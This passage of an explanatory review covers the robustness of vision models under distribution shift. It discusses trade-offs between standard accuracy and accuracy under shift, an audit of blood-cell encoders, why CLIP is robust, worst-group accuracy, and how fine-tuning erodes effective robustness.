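Sanyal and colleagues tested the idea on satellite images in which the geographic region was spuriously associated with the label. They gave each training image a wrong label with probability 0.5 and fine-tuned more than 400 networks, all pre-trained on ImageNet. Among networks that fitted the noisy labels perfectly, those with higher standard accuracy tended to have lower accuracy under shift. The two accuracies rose together when the labels were clean and, less closely, among networks that did not fit the noisy labels perfectly.

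On coloured digits, too, the trend turned negative only when enough labels were wrong, so a spurious feature alone was not enough to make it negative in these experiments. The two-feature example suggests why. With clean labels, a digit's shape can predict its class almost perfectly, and the best classifier relies little on colour. If a fraction η of the labels are wrong, shape can match at most 1 − η of them. Colour that is assigned according to these noisy labels still matches them as often as before, so with enough noise it becomes the better predictor.

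In a synthetic linear version of the experiment, larger training sets always raised standard accuracy, but with noisy labels they lowered accuracy under shift because the number of wrong labels to memorise grew with the dataset. However, wrong labels on half the images are an extreme case, and the satellite experiment shows that a negative trend is possible in large pre-trained networks but not how common it is.

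### Has anyone seen a trade-off on real data?

Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, searched for trade-offs on a very large scale. They drew 172 pairs of training and shifted distributions from 36 datasets and fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks with nine architectures, all pre-trained on ImageNet. Four patterns appeared:

- On some pairs, such as clip art and sketches, the two accuracies rose together.
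- On others, such as sketches and photographs, models with nearly the same high standard accuracy differed widely under shift.
- On pairs such as infographics and quick drawings, every model did badly under shift, whatever its standard accuracy.
- On the remaining pairs, such as photographs from two camera-trap locations, there was no clear trend.

They found no pair on which accuracy under shift fell as standard accuracy rose, and they advised developers to maximise standard accuracy. They also considered whether the second pattern arises because the standard test is too easy to separate good networks from bad ones. If so, they argued, the same networks should do best under every shift, but the networks' ranking seemed to change largely at random from one pair to the next.

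Teney, Oh and Abbasnejad (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, replied with a counterexample from Camelyon17, one of the datasets in that search. (ID and OOD stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution.) They took ten encoders that differed only in their random seed, froze each one and retrained its linear head for one to ten passes through the data. As training went on, standard accuracy tended to rise slightly while accuracy at the unseen hospital tended to fall.

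To see a wider range of heads, they also trained 24 at a time on the same encoder, with a penalty for relying on the same features. The pattern was much clearer among these heads. Accuracy under shift rose with standard accuracy up to a point, then fell while standard accuracy kept rising.

When the researchers kept only the ordinary heads trained for ten passes and plotted all ten encoders together, the falling trend disappeared, leaving the kind of vertical line that Wenzel and colleagues had reported. Studies that compare only fully trained models, or that discard models below the best standard accuracy, can't detect a trade-off. In a later version of the paper, Teney, Lin and colleagues cite a benchmark whose creators tuned every method for standard accuracy. All the methods reached 98% to 99%, and the creators reported no correlation between standard accuracy and accuracy under shift.

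The 2023 version tested five more datasets and reported inverse correlations on four, including internet comments, bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, and abstracts of scientific papers from different periods. That count is somewhat generous because on yearbook portraits, for example, the trend was mostly positive and reversed only among the most accurate models.

On Camelyon17 the effect among ordinary heads was also small, often a point or two. The ten encoders differed from each other by far more than that, and few developers would deploy the unusual heads that showed the large declines. The counterexample still shows that trade-offs do occur on real data. Because the encoders stayed frozen, it also doesn't depend on fine-tuning damaging the pre-trained features, which is a separate mechanism.

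The two sets of findings are compatible if the studies varied different things. In the two-feature example, models that differ in q lie on a rising line, while models that differ in λ lie on a falling one. Wenzel and colleagues varied architectures and training settings, which probably changed how well the networks extracted core features. Teney and colleagues held the encoder fixed within each comparison, so only how the head used the encoder's features could change.

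A regression example in the 2023 paper isolates this second kind of change. Each spurious feature equals the target plus noise, and the shift alters only the strength of the noise. Adding another such feature lowers the model's error on the training distribution, but raises its error under shift if the noise changes enough.

Maximising standard accuracy is still a reasonable default, but it is less reliable for choosing among heads or training stages for the same encoder. Wenzel and colleagues found that accuracy on another shifted dataset predicted accuracy under shift better than standard accuracy did. Teney and colleagues recommend testing on several distributions.

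### Can a test set with a clean trend reveal spurious features?

The sign of the trend also depends on the test set. Suppose that v matches the label in 90% of cases at the new hospital instead of 60%. The classifier that follows the spurious feature v then scores 95% on the original test and 90% on the shifted one, so it beats the classifier that uses only the core feature u, which scores 85% on both. In this example, the classifier that uses u scores higher on the shifted test only if v matches the label there less often than u does.

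Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) generalize this argument in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and prove that the positive linear trend disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading test sets they audited still show the trend. They conclude that these sets are unsuitable for testing this kind of robustness, and that doing well on them is not evidence that a model avoids spurious features.

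In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen says that people working with large pre-trained models tend to assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment. The test sets behind this assumption can't support it if they don't contain harmful changes in spurious features. They can still be good tests of other shifts, and a team that expects only those shifts can keep using them. For better tests, the paper suggests looking for natural interventions such as a pandemic, which changes associations in the data without anyone designing the change.

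A positive trend can also hide failures within a single test set. Suppose v matches the label 95% of the time on three quarters of the shifted examples and 60% of the time on the rest. The model that follows v scores 86% overall, slightly more than the core-only model's 85%, but on the difficult quarter it scores 60% while the core-only model scores 85%.

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method that searches for subsets of shifted data on which models with higher standard accuracy tend to have lower accuracy under shift. It found such subsets in widely used image test sets, and they sometimes made up more than half of the shifted set. A search through many possible subsets can turn up some of these by chance, so the result is most convincing where the subset is a recognisable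 group. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes an example from the same work, in which chest X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest cavity.

Even models that have failed completely can produce a strong linear fit. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) turned census records into sentences, used language models to convert the sentences into vectors, and trained classifiers on the vectors to predict income. Many of the classifiers gave the same answer for every person. Such a classifier's accuracy equals the share of people in the test set for whom that answer is correct, so all classifiers that give the same constant answer land on one point of the plot. A cluster like this, far from the other models, can raise R² even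 though it provides no information about the shift.

### Fifteen encoders and four collections of blood cells

An August 2026 audit of medical encoders by Sharma and Tapadiva shows how these problems can affect the choice of a foundation model. They compared 15 frozen encoders, some pre-trained on blood cells or tissue and others on general images. For each encoder, they trained a linear probe on the Acevedo collection of 10,298 images to sort white blood cells into five types. They then applied the probe, without further training, to three collections from other laboratories with different imaging equipment.

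Their measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each cell type. Each F1 score combines the share of that type's cells that the classifier finds with the share of its detections of that type that are correct. Nine of the encoders show the range.

| Encoder | Pre-training data | Acevedo (standard) | Matek | MLL23 | Rank on MLL23 | Raabin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedDino | blood cells | 0.994 | 0.544 | 0.704 | 1 | 0.450 |
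| DinoBloom-S | blood cells | 0.995 | 0.613 | 0.671 | 2 | 0.341 |
| DINOv2-B | general images | 0.991 | 0.595 | 0.650 | 3 | 0.444 |
| Lunit-DINO | tissue | 0.995 | 0.409 | 0.609 | 5 | 0.288 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 0.993 | 0.616 | 0.571 | 7 | 0.439 |
| DinoBloom-B | blood cells | 0.997 | 0.635 | 0.553 | 9 | 0.448 |
| DinoBloom-L | blood cells | 0.997 | 0.648 | 0.552 | 10 | 0.385 |
| Phikon | tissue | 0.995 | 0.448 | 0.410 | 14 | 0.265 |
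| CLIP-B/16 | images and text | 0.981 | 0.387 | 0.386 | 15 | 0.337 |

All 15 encoders scored at least 0.98 on the standard test. Sharma and Tapadiva report drops of 34% to 72% on the other collections, though their full results range from 29% for RedDino on MLL23 to 75% for the general encoder DINOv2-S on Raabin. DinoBloom-L narrowly led on the standard test but ranked 10th of 15 on MLL23. Specialised pre-training did not guarantee robustness either, since the two tissue encoders had identical standard scores but differed by 0.2 on MLL23.

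The rank correlation between the standard scores and the MLL23 scores was only 0.27. This figure is imprecise because, with 15 encoders, the standard error for unrelated rankings is about the same size. The pattern across all four collections is more reliable. Sharma and Tapadiva trained on each collection in turn and tested on the other three. The median rank correlation over the 12 combinations was 0.45, and the encoder with the best standard score lost its lead in eight of them.

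This is closer to underspecification than to a trade-off. The standard scores are too similar to distinguish the encoders well, and DinoBloom-L was still the best of the 15 on Matek. The standard score can also be a poor guide to performance under shift. A small network trained from scratch on Acevedo scored only 0.908 on the standard test, yet its 0.584 on Matek beat ten of the 15 foundation encoders. On MLL23 and Raabin it did worse than all of them.

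Several limits apply to the ranking:

- **Pre-training overlap.** DinoBloom's pre-training data included all three of the other collections, so the audit has no unseen target for it. One would expect this to help DinoBloom, which makes its fall on MLL23 more surprising, but Sharma and Tapadiva can't separate the effect of earlier exposure from that of the change in equipment.
- **Image size.** All encoders received images of 224 × 224 pixels, while DinoBloom's default is 518. At its default size DinoBloom-L rose to the middle of the ranking on MLL23, still below RedDino and DinoBloom-S.
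- **The probe.** With a nearest-neighbour classifier instead of a linear head, the median rank correlation was 0.65. It was still only 0.34 from Acevedo to Raabin.
- **Patients.** The researchers split the Acevedo collection by image because patient identifiers were not consistently available. Cells from one patient may therefore appear in both the training and the test set, which could inflate the standard scores.

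Part of the loss came from the head rather than the encoder. The average value of many features had shifted in the new collections, so a head fitted to Acevedo no longer matched them. Recentring the features with unlabelled images from the new source helped when all cell types were equally common. With a realistic mixture, in which neutrophils dominate, it lowered macro-F1 by about 0.07, because the average then also reflected the mixture of cell types. Recentring with equal weight for each predicted type raised the mean score in all 18 test scenarios, by 0.059 on average. The encoders had therefore preserved some information about the cells that the original heads could not use.

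The probes were also overconfident on the other collections. Their expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, rose from 0.004 on the standard test to 0.35 on those collections. In the two-feature example it rises from zero to 0.30 for a similar reason, because the classifier keeps the confidence that was right for its training data.

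The usual remedy for miscalibration is to rescale all confidences by a single number, the temperature. Fitting the temperature on Acevedo reduced the calibration error on the new collection only to 0.32, because the probes were already well calibrated on Acevedo. Fitting it with labels from the new collection reduced the error to 0.07, but a laboratory that has such labels can also measure the accuracy directly.

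## How much robustness does pre-training give, and what causes it?

CLIP came last of the 15 encoders on one of the blood-cell collections, but in 2021 tests on everyday photographs and drawings, it lost far less accuracy under natural shifts than ImageNet classifiers of similar standard accuracy. Much of the later research on pre-training and robustness is about why this happened.

### How CLIP learns and classifies

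Radford and colleagues collected their 400 million image-text pairs by searching for 500,000 words and phrases, with at most 20,000 pairs for each. They trained CLIP on batches of 32,768 pairs. Write zᵢ for the vector of the i-th image in a batch and tⱼ for the vector of the j-th text, both scaled to length one. Their product zᵢ·tⱼ then measures how similar they are, and the model converts these similarities into a probability that image i belongs with text j:

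p(j | i) = exp(zᵢ·tⱼ / T) / Σₖ exp(zᵢ·tₖ / T).

The temperature T, which training also adjusts, sets how strongly a small difference in similarity affects the probabilities. The loss for image i is −ln p(i | i), which is small when the image's true text gets a high probability. A second loss scores each text against all the images in the batch in the same way, and training minimises the average of the two. Each batch works like a classification task with 32,768 classes and one example of each.

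Zero-shot classification uses the same formula with class descriptions in place of captions. Suppose T is 0.01 and an image has similarities of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.20 to "a photo of a banana", "a photo of a lemon" and "a photo of a canoe". The probabilities are then about 95%, 5% and 0.03%.

The wording of the descriptions affects accuracy, because web captions are rarely single words and a bare class name can be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the bird. Putting "a photo of a" before each class name raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging the text vectors from 80 such templates added another 3.5.

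### The 2021 result

Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on the seven natural shifts that Taori and colleagues had used, which include ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet made five times as many mistakes on these sets as on ImageNet. Zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%. On ImageNetV2, CLIP lost about 6 points, while most ImageNet models lose about 12. ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs, so CLIP's improvement there can't come from being able to recognise drawings.

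One possible explanation is that a zero-shot model can't learn associations that hold only in ImageNet, because it never trains on ImageNet's labelled images. It can still exploit associations that web pictures share with the test set, as Radford and colleagues pointed out. They also cautioned that their result doesn't prove that training on ImageNet causes the usual gap, since CLIP differs from ordinary classifiers in its data and its use of language as well. (Most of the advantage does disappear when CLIP is trained on ImageNet's labels.)

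Some of the gain came from being able to choose class names. One test set of YouTube frames has a class called "person", which ImageNet lacks. With an ImageNet model, classes such as baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver have to stand in for it, whereas a CLIP user can write "person". Writing new class names for each test set raised average effective robustness by 5 points, with most of the improvement on a few sets. Radford and colleagues also repeatedly checked scores on full validation sets while developing CLIP, so labelled data had some influence on the zero-shot results.

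### Five possible causes

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examines five possible causes of the gain: the size of the training set, the distribution of its images, language supervision during training, language prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss described above.

To isolate the effect of language supervision, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and class labels. ImageNet provides only labels, but many of its images come from the photo site Flickr, and an older release lists their web addresses. The researchers used these addresses to recover the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 training images, and called the result ImageNet-Captions. For 94% of the images, the text contains the name of the correct class.

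They trained a ResNet-50 on these pictures in two ways, with CLIP's loss on the captions and as an ordinary classifier on the labels. On a plot of accuracy under shift against ImageNet accuracy, both kinds of model followed roughly the same trend, far below the original CLIP. If language supervision made models robust, the models trained on captions should have been above the classifiers. Starting from the original CLIP's text encoder, which had already learned from 400 million image-text pairs, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

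CLIP training gave no gain in effective robustness even when the researchers replaced the noisy captions with templates containing the class name. With the templates, it reached 50.5% on ImageNet, slightly more than the ordinary classifier's 48.7%. The best model trained on the original captions had reached only 31.5%.

They then tried the reverse experiment on YFCC-15M, a set of image-text pairs on which CLIP does become robust. First they trained an encoder on the images alone with SimCLR, a method that teaches an encoder to produce similar vectors for two altered copies of the same picture. Next they searched the captions for ImageNet class names, which gave them labels for 1.7 million pictures, and fine-tuned the encoder as an ordinary classifier. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP. The two had similar effective robustness,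 although the classifier used text only as a source of labels.

Changing the prompts had no real effect either. In more than a hundred experiments with different templates, class names and random words, some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. Random guessing has the same effect. If the ordinary model from the illustrative line, with a standard accuracy of 85% and 76.9% under shift, guesses at random on half of all images, its accuracies fall to 42.5% and 38.5%, because nearly every guess among 1,000 classes is wrong. The baseline for a model with 42.5% standard accuracy is only 31.2% under shift, so ρ rises from zero to about 7 points even though the model is much less accurate.

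The contrastive loss did not explain the gain either. Fang and colleagues pre-trained models on ImageNet with several contrastive methods, and the models showed little or no effective robustness. They concluded that the training distribution explains nearly all of CLIP's robustness. In their view, language helps only indirectly, because captions let developers use varied web images without labeling them.

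The case against training-set size as a cause of robustness is weaker than the rest of the argument. Fang and colleagues ran no new experiments on it and relied on the earlier experiments with subsets of ImageNet and other training sets, but CLIP's training set is about 300 times larger than ImageNet. YFCC-15M is more than 30 times as large as ImageNet-Captions, so comparing the two changes both size and distribution. Training only on the 1.7 million labelled YFCC pictures would have come closer to separating the two effects, but those models were too inaccurate to compare with CLIP.

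Later evidence makes dataset size alone a less likely explanation. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) compared zero-shot CLIP models trained on six datasets of about 12 million to 2 billion image-text pairs. Models from all six were more robust than supervised ImageNet models with the same architecture, so some gain is possible without hundreds of millions of pairs. However, CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions had no effective robustness and typically lost more than half of their accuracy under shift.

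If CLIP's advantage comes from its training data, that would also explain why its effective robustness nearly vanished when Shi and colleagues controlled for accuracy on web images.

### More data or different data?

In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They pre-trained networks on various sets of images and fine-tuned them on iWildCam, which has about 130,000 training photographs of 182 animal species. They then plotted macro-F1 on photographs from new cameras against macro-F1 on those from the training cameras, to find out which properties of the pre-training data raise the resulting line above the line for networks trained from scratch.

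The number of images mattered most. Pre-training on 5,000 images gave roughly the same line as no pre-training, 25,000 images gave a clear improvement, and larger sets raised the line further. Most of the other changes had little effect:

- Pre-training on ImageNet's objects made the networks as robust as pre-training on its animals, although the final task involves only animals.
- With 60,000 images in total, it made no difference whether they came from many classes or from fewer classes with more images each.
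- Merging ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 232 lowered the line slightly. Merging them into five lowered it more, but it stayed well above the line for training from scratch.
- With 150,000 images, photographs from ImageNet, photographs from the nature site iNaturalist and pictures generated by Stable Diffusion worked equally well. Abstract fractal patterns helped much less, but still more than no pre-training.

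The studies seem to conflict over quantity because they refer to different data. Fang and colleagues, who dismiss quantity as a cause, relied on subsets of the task's own training data. Adding more of these images only moves a model along the line. Ramanujan and colleagues, who consider quantity the main cause, varied the amount of pre-training data, which came from outside the camera traps. More of this data can make a network robust to changes that are rare or absent in the fine-tuning photographs. Both sets of findings suggest that robustness comes from data outside the task's own distribution.

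The two studies differ on how much the source of that data matters, which may be because they tested different kinds of shift. A model needs experience with drawings to do well on ImageNet-Sketch, and collections vary in how many drawings they contain. A new camera trap changes the background, lighting and angle, which vary in almost any large set of photographs. Neither study tests this explanation. Ramanujan and colleagues also measured robustness only after fine-tuning, which may have removed differences between the encoders.

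The effect of adding more pre-training data also seems to level off. Ramanujan and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models pre-trained on 15 million to 400 million image-text pairs, and all fell on the same line as networks pre-trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images. Why pre-training raises the line on iWildCam but not on FMoW is still unknown.

### Does CLIP generalise, or has it trained on similar pictures?

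If the data explain CLIP's robustness, the shifted test sets may resemble its training images. Radford and colleagues found a case that supports this. Zero-shot CLIP reads digitally rendered text well, and such text is common in its training data. But it scored only 88% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, which is worse than logistic regression on the raw pixels. When they searched the training data, they found almost no images like MNIST's.

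Radford and colleagues concluded that CLIP does little to fix the brittle generalisation of deep learning. It relies on the training set being so varied that every input will resemble something in it, which they called "a naive assumption that, as MNIST demonstrates, is easy to violate". CLIP still scored far above the 10% that guessing would give on MNIST, so it had learned a good deal that carried over to unfamiliar digits.

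Near-duplicates of test images in the training data explain little of CLIP's performance. Radford and colleagues searched the training data for near-duplicates of images from 35 datasets and found a median overlap of 2.2%. Accuracy on each full dataset rarely differed by more than 0.1 percentage points from accuracy on its images without duplicates. The largest difference was 0.6 points, on a set of bird photographs with 12.1% overlap. They could not check how many duplicates their detector had missed among 400 million images. A search for duplicates also leaves out pictures that are merely similar, such as another artist's sketch of the same animal.

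Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether CLIP is more accurate on images that resemble its training data. They measured similarity as the cosine between two images' CLIP vectors. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of image-text pairs, correctly classified 35% of ImageNet-Sketch images with no close match in the training data and 69% of those with a near-duplicate.

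Common kinds of sketch may also be easier to recognise, so this correlation doesn't show that the close matches caused the higher accuracy. The researchers therefore removed the close matches and retrained CLIP. They started with about 200 million deduplicated LAION images and added ImageNet's training set. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet image and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that one. The remaining training set was no closer to ImageNet-Sketch than ImageNet is.

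This removed 8.3 million images, and accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same standard accuracy, about 68%, would be expected to score roughly 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP had scored about 36 points above that, and the deleted images account for around 5 of those points. On ImageNet-R, the corresponding deletion lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%.

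The experiment rules out close matches as the main explanation, but it doesn't show that CLIP can recognise sketches without training on any. The training data still included sketches of other objects, and sketches of the same objects that were less similar to the test images than the nearest ImageNet picture was. A model might learn what drawings look like from a sketched cat, learn about dogs from photographs, and combine the two to recognise a sketched dog. Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave open whether CLIP does this. Removing every sketch would have required defining what counts as one, and they were unsure how to treat tattoos or small drawings on photographed objects.

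Similarity in a looser sense clearly matters. After the training images least similar to the test sets were deleted, a model trained on the remaining 100 million matched the model trained on 200 million. Deleting the most similar images first lowered accuracy much faster than deleting images at random.

Another approach is to create test images that are unlikely to have counterparts on the web. ImageNet-C, an older test set of synthetic corruptions such as blur and noise, no longer meets this condition because blurred and noisy pictures are common online. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six stranger distortions and applied them at five strengths to ImageNet pictures sorted into 16 broad classes. They tested 58 vision models and 19 people.

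The table gives the accuracy of one large model pre-trained with the CLIP objective and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The model scored 99.8% on undistorted images.

| Distortion | Accuracy | Accuracy after training on the distortions | Best model against best human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of small pictures | 45.2% | 80.6% | similar |
| Bent vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | similar |
| Digital glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% | similar |
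| Checkerboard of light and dark | 88.2% | 97.8% | model far ahead |
| Overlapping geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | model far ahead |
| Stickers of other images | 24.6% | 67.4% | model far ahead |

The third column shows that most of the distorted pictures still contain enough information to identify the object. The model averaged 57% over the six distortions, so its nearly perfect standard score was a poor predictor of these failures.

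Earlier studies had found humans far more robust than models, but in this study the best models matched or beat the best human on every distortion overall, though people were still ahead on the strongest version of the vertical lines. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that models have become better at handling unexpected inputs, and not only because they trained on similar ones.

That conclusion depends on how unfamiliar the distortions are. Part of the evidence is that LAION-C is harder for models than ImageNet-C, but a test can be hard for other reasons. By a second measure, which compares the statistics of CLIP vectors, LAION-C is further from a sample of web images than ImageNet-C is (a distance of about 70 against 40). Neither result rules out similar distortions in the training data. The distortions are also synthetic, so a good score on them doesn't guarantee robustness to images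 from a new hospital or camera.

### Specialised images with few labels

Web images cover some subjects much better than others. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues, 2023) compared encoders when only about 1,000 to 30,000 labelled images were available. Apart from zero-shot CLIP, each model in the table is a frozen encoder of the same size with a classifier trained on top. DINO and MSN learned from ImageNet's images without labels. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then accuracy under shift. For the trained classifiers, both figures are averages over three training set sizes.

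| Model | ImageNet | iWildCam | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 67.9 / 57.4 | 9.7 / 16.8 | 50.5 / 51.6 |
| CLIP | 50.8 / 27.5 | 23.8 / 19.1 | 84.9 / 77.3 |
| MSN | 61.4 / 22.8 | 24.8 / 19.7 | 86.4 / 78.8 |
| DINO | 56.7 / 22.0 | 27.4 / 19.8 | 86.9 / 84.3 |

CLIP had the highest accuracy on the ImageNet shifts, even with a trained classifier that had lower standard accuracy than DINO and MSN. DINO did best on the other two datasets, although it had learned from about 1.3 million images and CLIP from 400 million. Zero-shot CLIP's accuracy was close to chance on the tumour slides of Camelyon17.

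On iWildCam, DINO leads by only 0.7 points under shift, but by almost 4 points in standard accuracy. CLIP's score under shift is about what one would expect from its standard accuracy and the other encoders' scores. This fits the finding by Ramanujan and colleagues that CLIP and ImageNet pre-training give the same line on iWildCam. The two test sets are also not equally hard, since zero-shot CLIP, which had not trained on photographs from either group of cameras, scored 7 points higher on the shifted set.

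Camelyon17 is stronger evidence against CLIP, because DINO led by 7 points at the unseen hospital but by only 2 on the standard test. Singh and colleagues also found that pre-training on a larger dataset could give lower accuracy on shifted data. A supervised encoder pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet, scored 81.1% at the unseen hospital, compared with 83.2% for one pre-trained on the usual 1,000 classes. On iWildCam's new cameras, the ImageNet-21k encoder scored 16.9% and the other scored 18.6%.

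## What does fine-tuning do to the robustness of a pre-trained model?

Fitting a linear probe to CLIP on ImageNet's training set raised its ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points but slightly lowered its average accuracy under natural shifts. Radford and colleagues note that a gain of that size had taken the field roughly three years. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R. It didn't change significantly on two sets of video frames, and only ImageNetV2 showed a clear gain. Because ImageNetV2 closely follows ImageNet's own collection procedure, most of what the probe learned from the labels seems to apply only to pictures gathered that way.

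The encoder stayed frozen in this experiment, so the whole change came from the head. CLIP's text encoder produces the rows of the zero-shot head, whereas the probe's rows are fitted only to ImageNet's labelled photographs, which gives each feature the weight that works best on those photographs. Radford and colleagues asked whether the probe had gained its 9.2 points by exploiting spurious correlations, and whether full fine-tuning would have the same effect, but said they had no confident answer to either question.

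They also fitted probes to 1, 2, 4 and so on, up to 128 labelled images per class. With 16 images per class, the probe matched the zero-shot model on ImageNet but was less robust to the shifts. Since the two models had the same encoder and the same standard accuracy, the difference in robustness must come from how their classification heads were produced. More labelled images raised ImageNet accuracy further but reduced effective robustness, which almost disappeared when the probe used the full training set. Part of the robustness lost with few images may be due to the method, because a probe of this kind is trained from scratch and doesn't use the text encoder's information about the classes.

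### Worse results for the worst-served group

Average accuracy can also obscure how a new head affects accuracy on a minority of the inputs. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (Zhang and Ré, 2022) divides the images of each class into groups and reports accuracy on the group with the lowest score. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, most waterbirds appear against water, and those shown on land form a small group. Every group occurs in the training data, so the shift is only in how common each group is.

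Zhang and Ré compared zero-shot CLIP with a linear probe and an adapter, keeping the encoder frozen. The adapter is a small two-layer network that transforms the representation before the model compares it with the text encoder's class vectors. Each cell gives average accuracy, then accuracy on the worst group.

| Dataset | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 92.2 / 36.6 | 93.5 / 7.9 | 96.0 / 60.8 |
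| CelebA (celebrity faces) | 81.9 / 74.0 | 94.7 / 11.9 | 94.2 / 36.1 |
| Living-17 (animals) | 86.7 / 6.0 | 90.8 / 53.3 | 94.0 / 70.7 |
| CIFAR-10.02 (two photo sources) | 69.9 / 39.1 | 77.7 / 51.3 | 86.0 / 68.8 |

On CelebA, the probe raised average accuracy by almost 13 points but lowered accuracy on the worst group by 62 points. A developer who looked only at the average would have seen a clear improvement. On the last two datasets, both methods greatly improved accuracy on the worst group. Zero-shot use did not protect that group, since CLIP recognised only 6% of it in Living-17.

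Rare groups do not fully explain the harm. The smallest group in CIFAR-10.02 has about a tenth as many training images as the largest, yet the probe helped that group. Waterbirds and CelebA also contain a spurious feature, such as the background in Waterbirds, that is misleading for the rare group. As in the earlier example with two features, a head fitted to such data gives the misleading feature a large weight.

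The representation had kept most of the information needed. Zhang and Ré trained another adapter with an additional objective that draws together images of the same class that lie far apart in the representation. Across nine benchmarks, this adapter raised worst-group accuracy by 8.5 to 56 points over zero-shot use, without group labels or changes to the encoder.

### Effective robustness rises and then fades

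Full fine-tuning changes the encoder as well. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) measured effective robustness, ρ, after every pass through the task data, not only at the end. They took networks pre-trained on ImageNet, fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10, and tested them on CIFAR-10.1, a close re-creation of the CIFAR-10 test set. They also took larger networks pre-trained on Google's JFT images and fine-tuned them on ImageNet.

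The pre-trained networks' ρ rose early in fine-tuning, peaked, and then gradually declined. By the end of fine-tuning, it had vanished on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 but was still above zero on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Networks trained from scratch never had much ρ.

Accuracy under shift kept rising while ρ disappeared. This is possible because the baseline rises too, and near the top it rises faster than standard accuracy. The line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted for CIFAR-10.1 is

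logit β(x) = 0.8318 · logit x − 0.4736.

The baseline predicts 82.6% accuracy under shift for a model with 92% standard accuracy, and 94.1% for a model with 98%. Suppose a network scores 92% on the standard test and 86% under shift halfway through fine-tuning, then 98% and 94% at the end. Its ρ, the difference between its accuracy under shift and the baseline's prediction, falls from more than 3 points to about zero, but its accuracy under shift rises by 8 points. The fully fine-tuned network is therefore the better one to use. The lost ρ matters to someone hoping that pre-training would make the final model lose less accuracy under shift than other models with the same standard accuracy.

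Larger and more varied pre-training sets raised the peak, as did larger networks. The peak was about a point lower when networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21k were also trained on the smaller, ordinary ImageNet before being fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning on the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images produced a higher ρ than fine-tuning on 5,000 random ones, but the networks ended up less accurate.

A network at peak ρ also makes different mistakes from ordinary models. The standard ImageNet models in the comparison all misclassified the same 4.8% of the test images. The best network at peak ρ got a tenth of those right, 237 images spread over 198 classes, and the researchers found no pattern when they inspected them. By the end of fine-tuning, the network's errors overlapped with those of standard models about as much as standard models' errors overlap with one another.

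The loss of ρ doesn't seem to come from the network forgetting its pre-training. Andreassen and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-18 whose ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39% as it learned CIFAR-10. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data kept its ImageNet accuracy at 63% but didn't preserve any more of its ρ. Fine-tuning with the original ImageNet classes as targets didn't help either, nor did varying the difficulty of the examples over time.

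Effective robustness (ρ) rose and fell in much the same way whether fine-tuning updated the whole network or only the last layer. It can therefore fade without any change to the encoder, as it did with CLIP's linear probe.

### How a poor head distorts a good encoder

Changing the encoder can do further damage when the shift is large. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) traced this damage to the new head. Fine-tuning usually begins with a good encoder and a head whose weights are random or zero, so the predictions are badly wrong at first. Training corrects them by changing the head and the encoder together.

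For a linear encoder B and a head v, with squared error as the loss, each training step changes the encoder in proportion to

Σᵢ (yᵢ − v·Bxᵢ) v xᵢᵀ.

The term in brackets is the error on example i, so a poor head keeps the updates large for longer. Every update is also a combination of the training inputs xᵢ, so if a direction u is perpendicular to all of them, the update doesn't change Bu. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features only along directions that the task data cover, which Kumar and colleagues call feature distortion.

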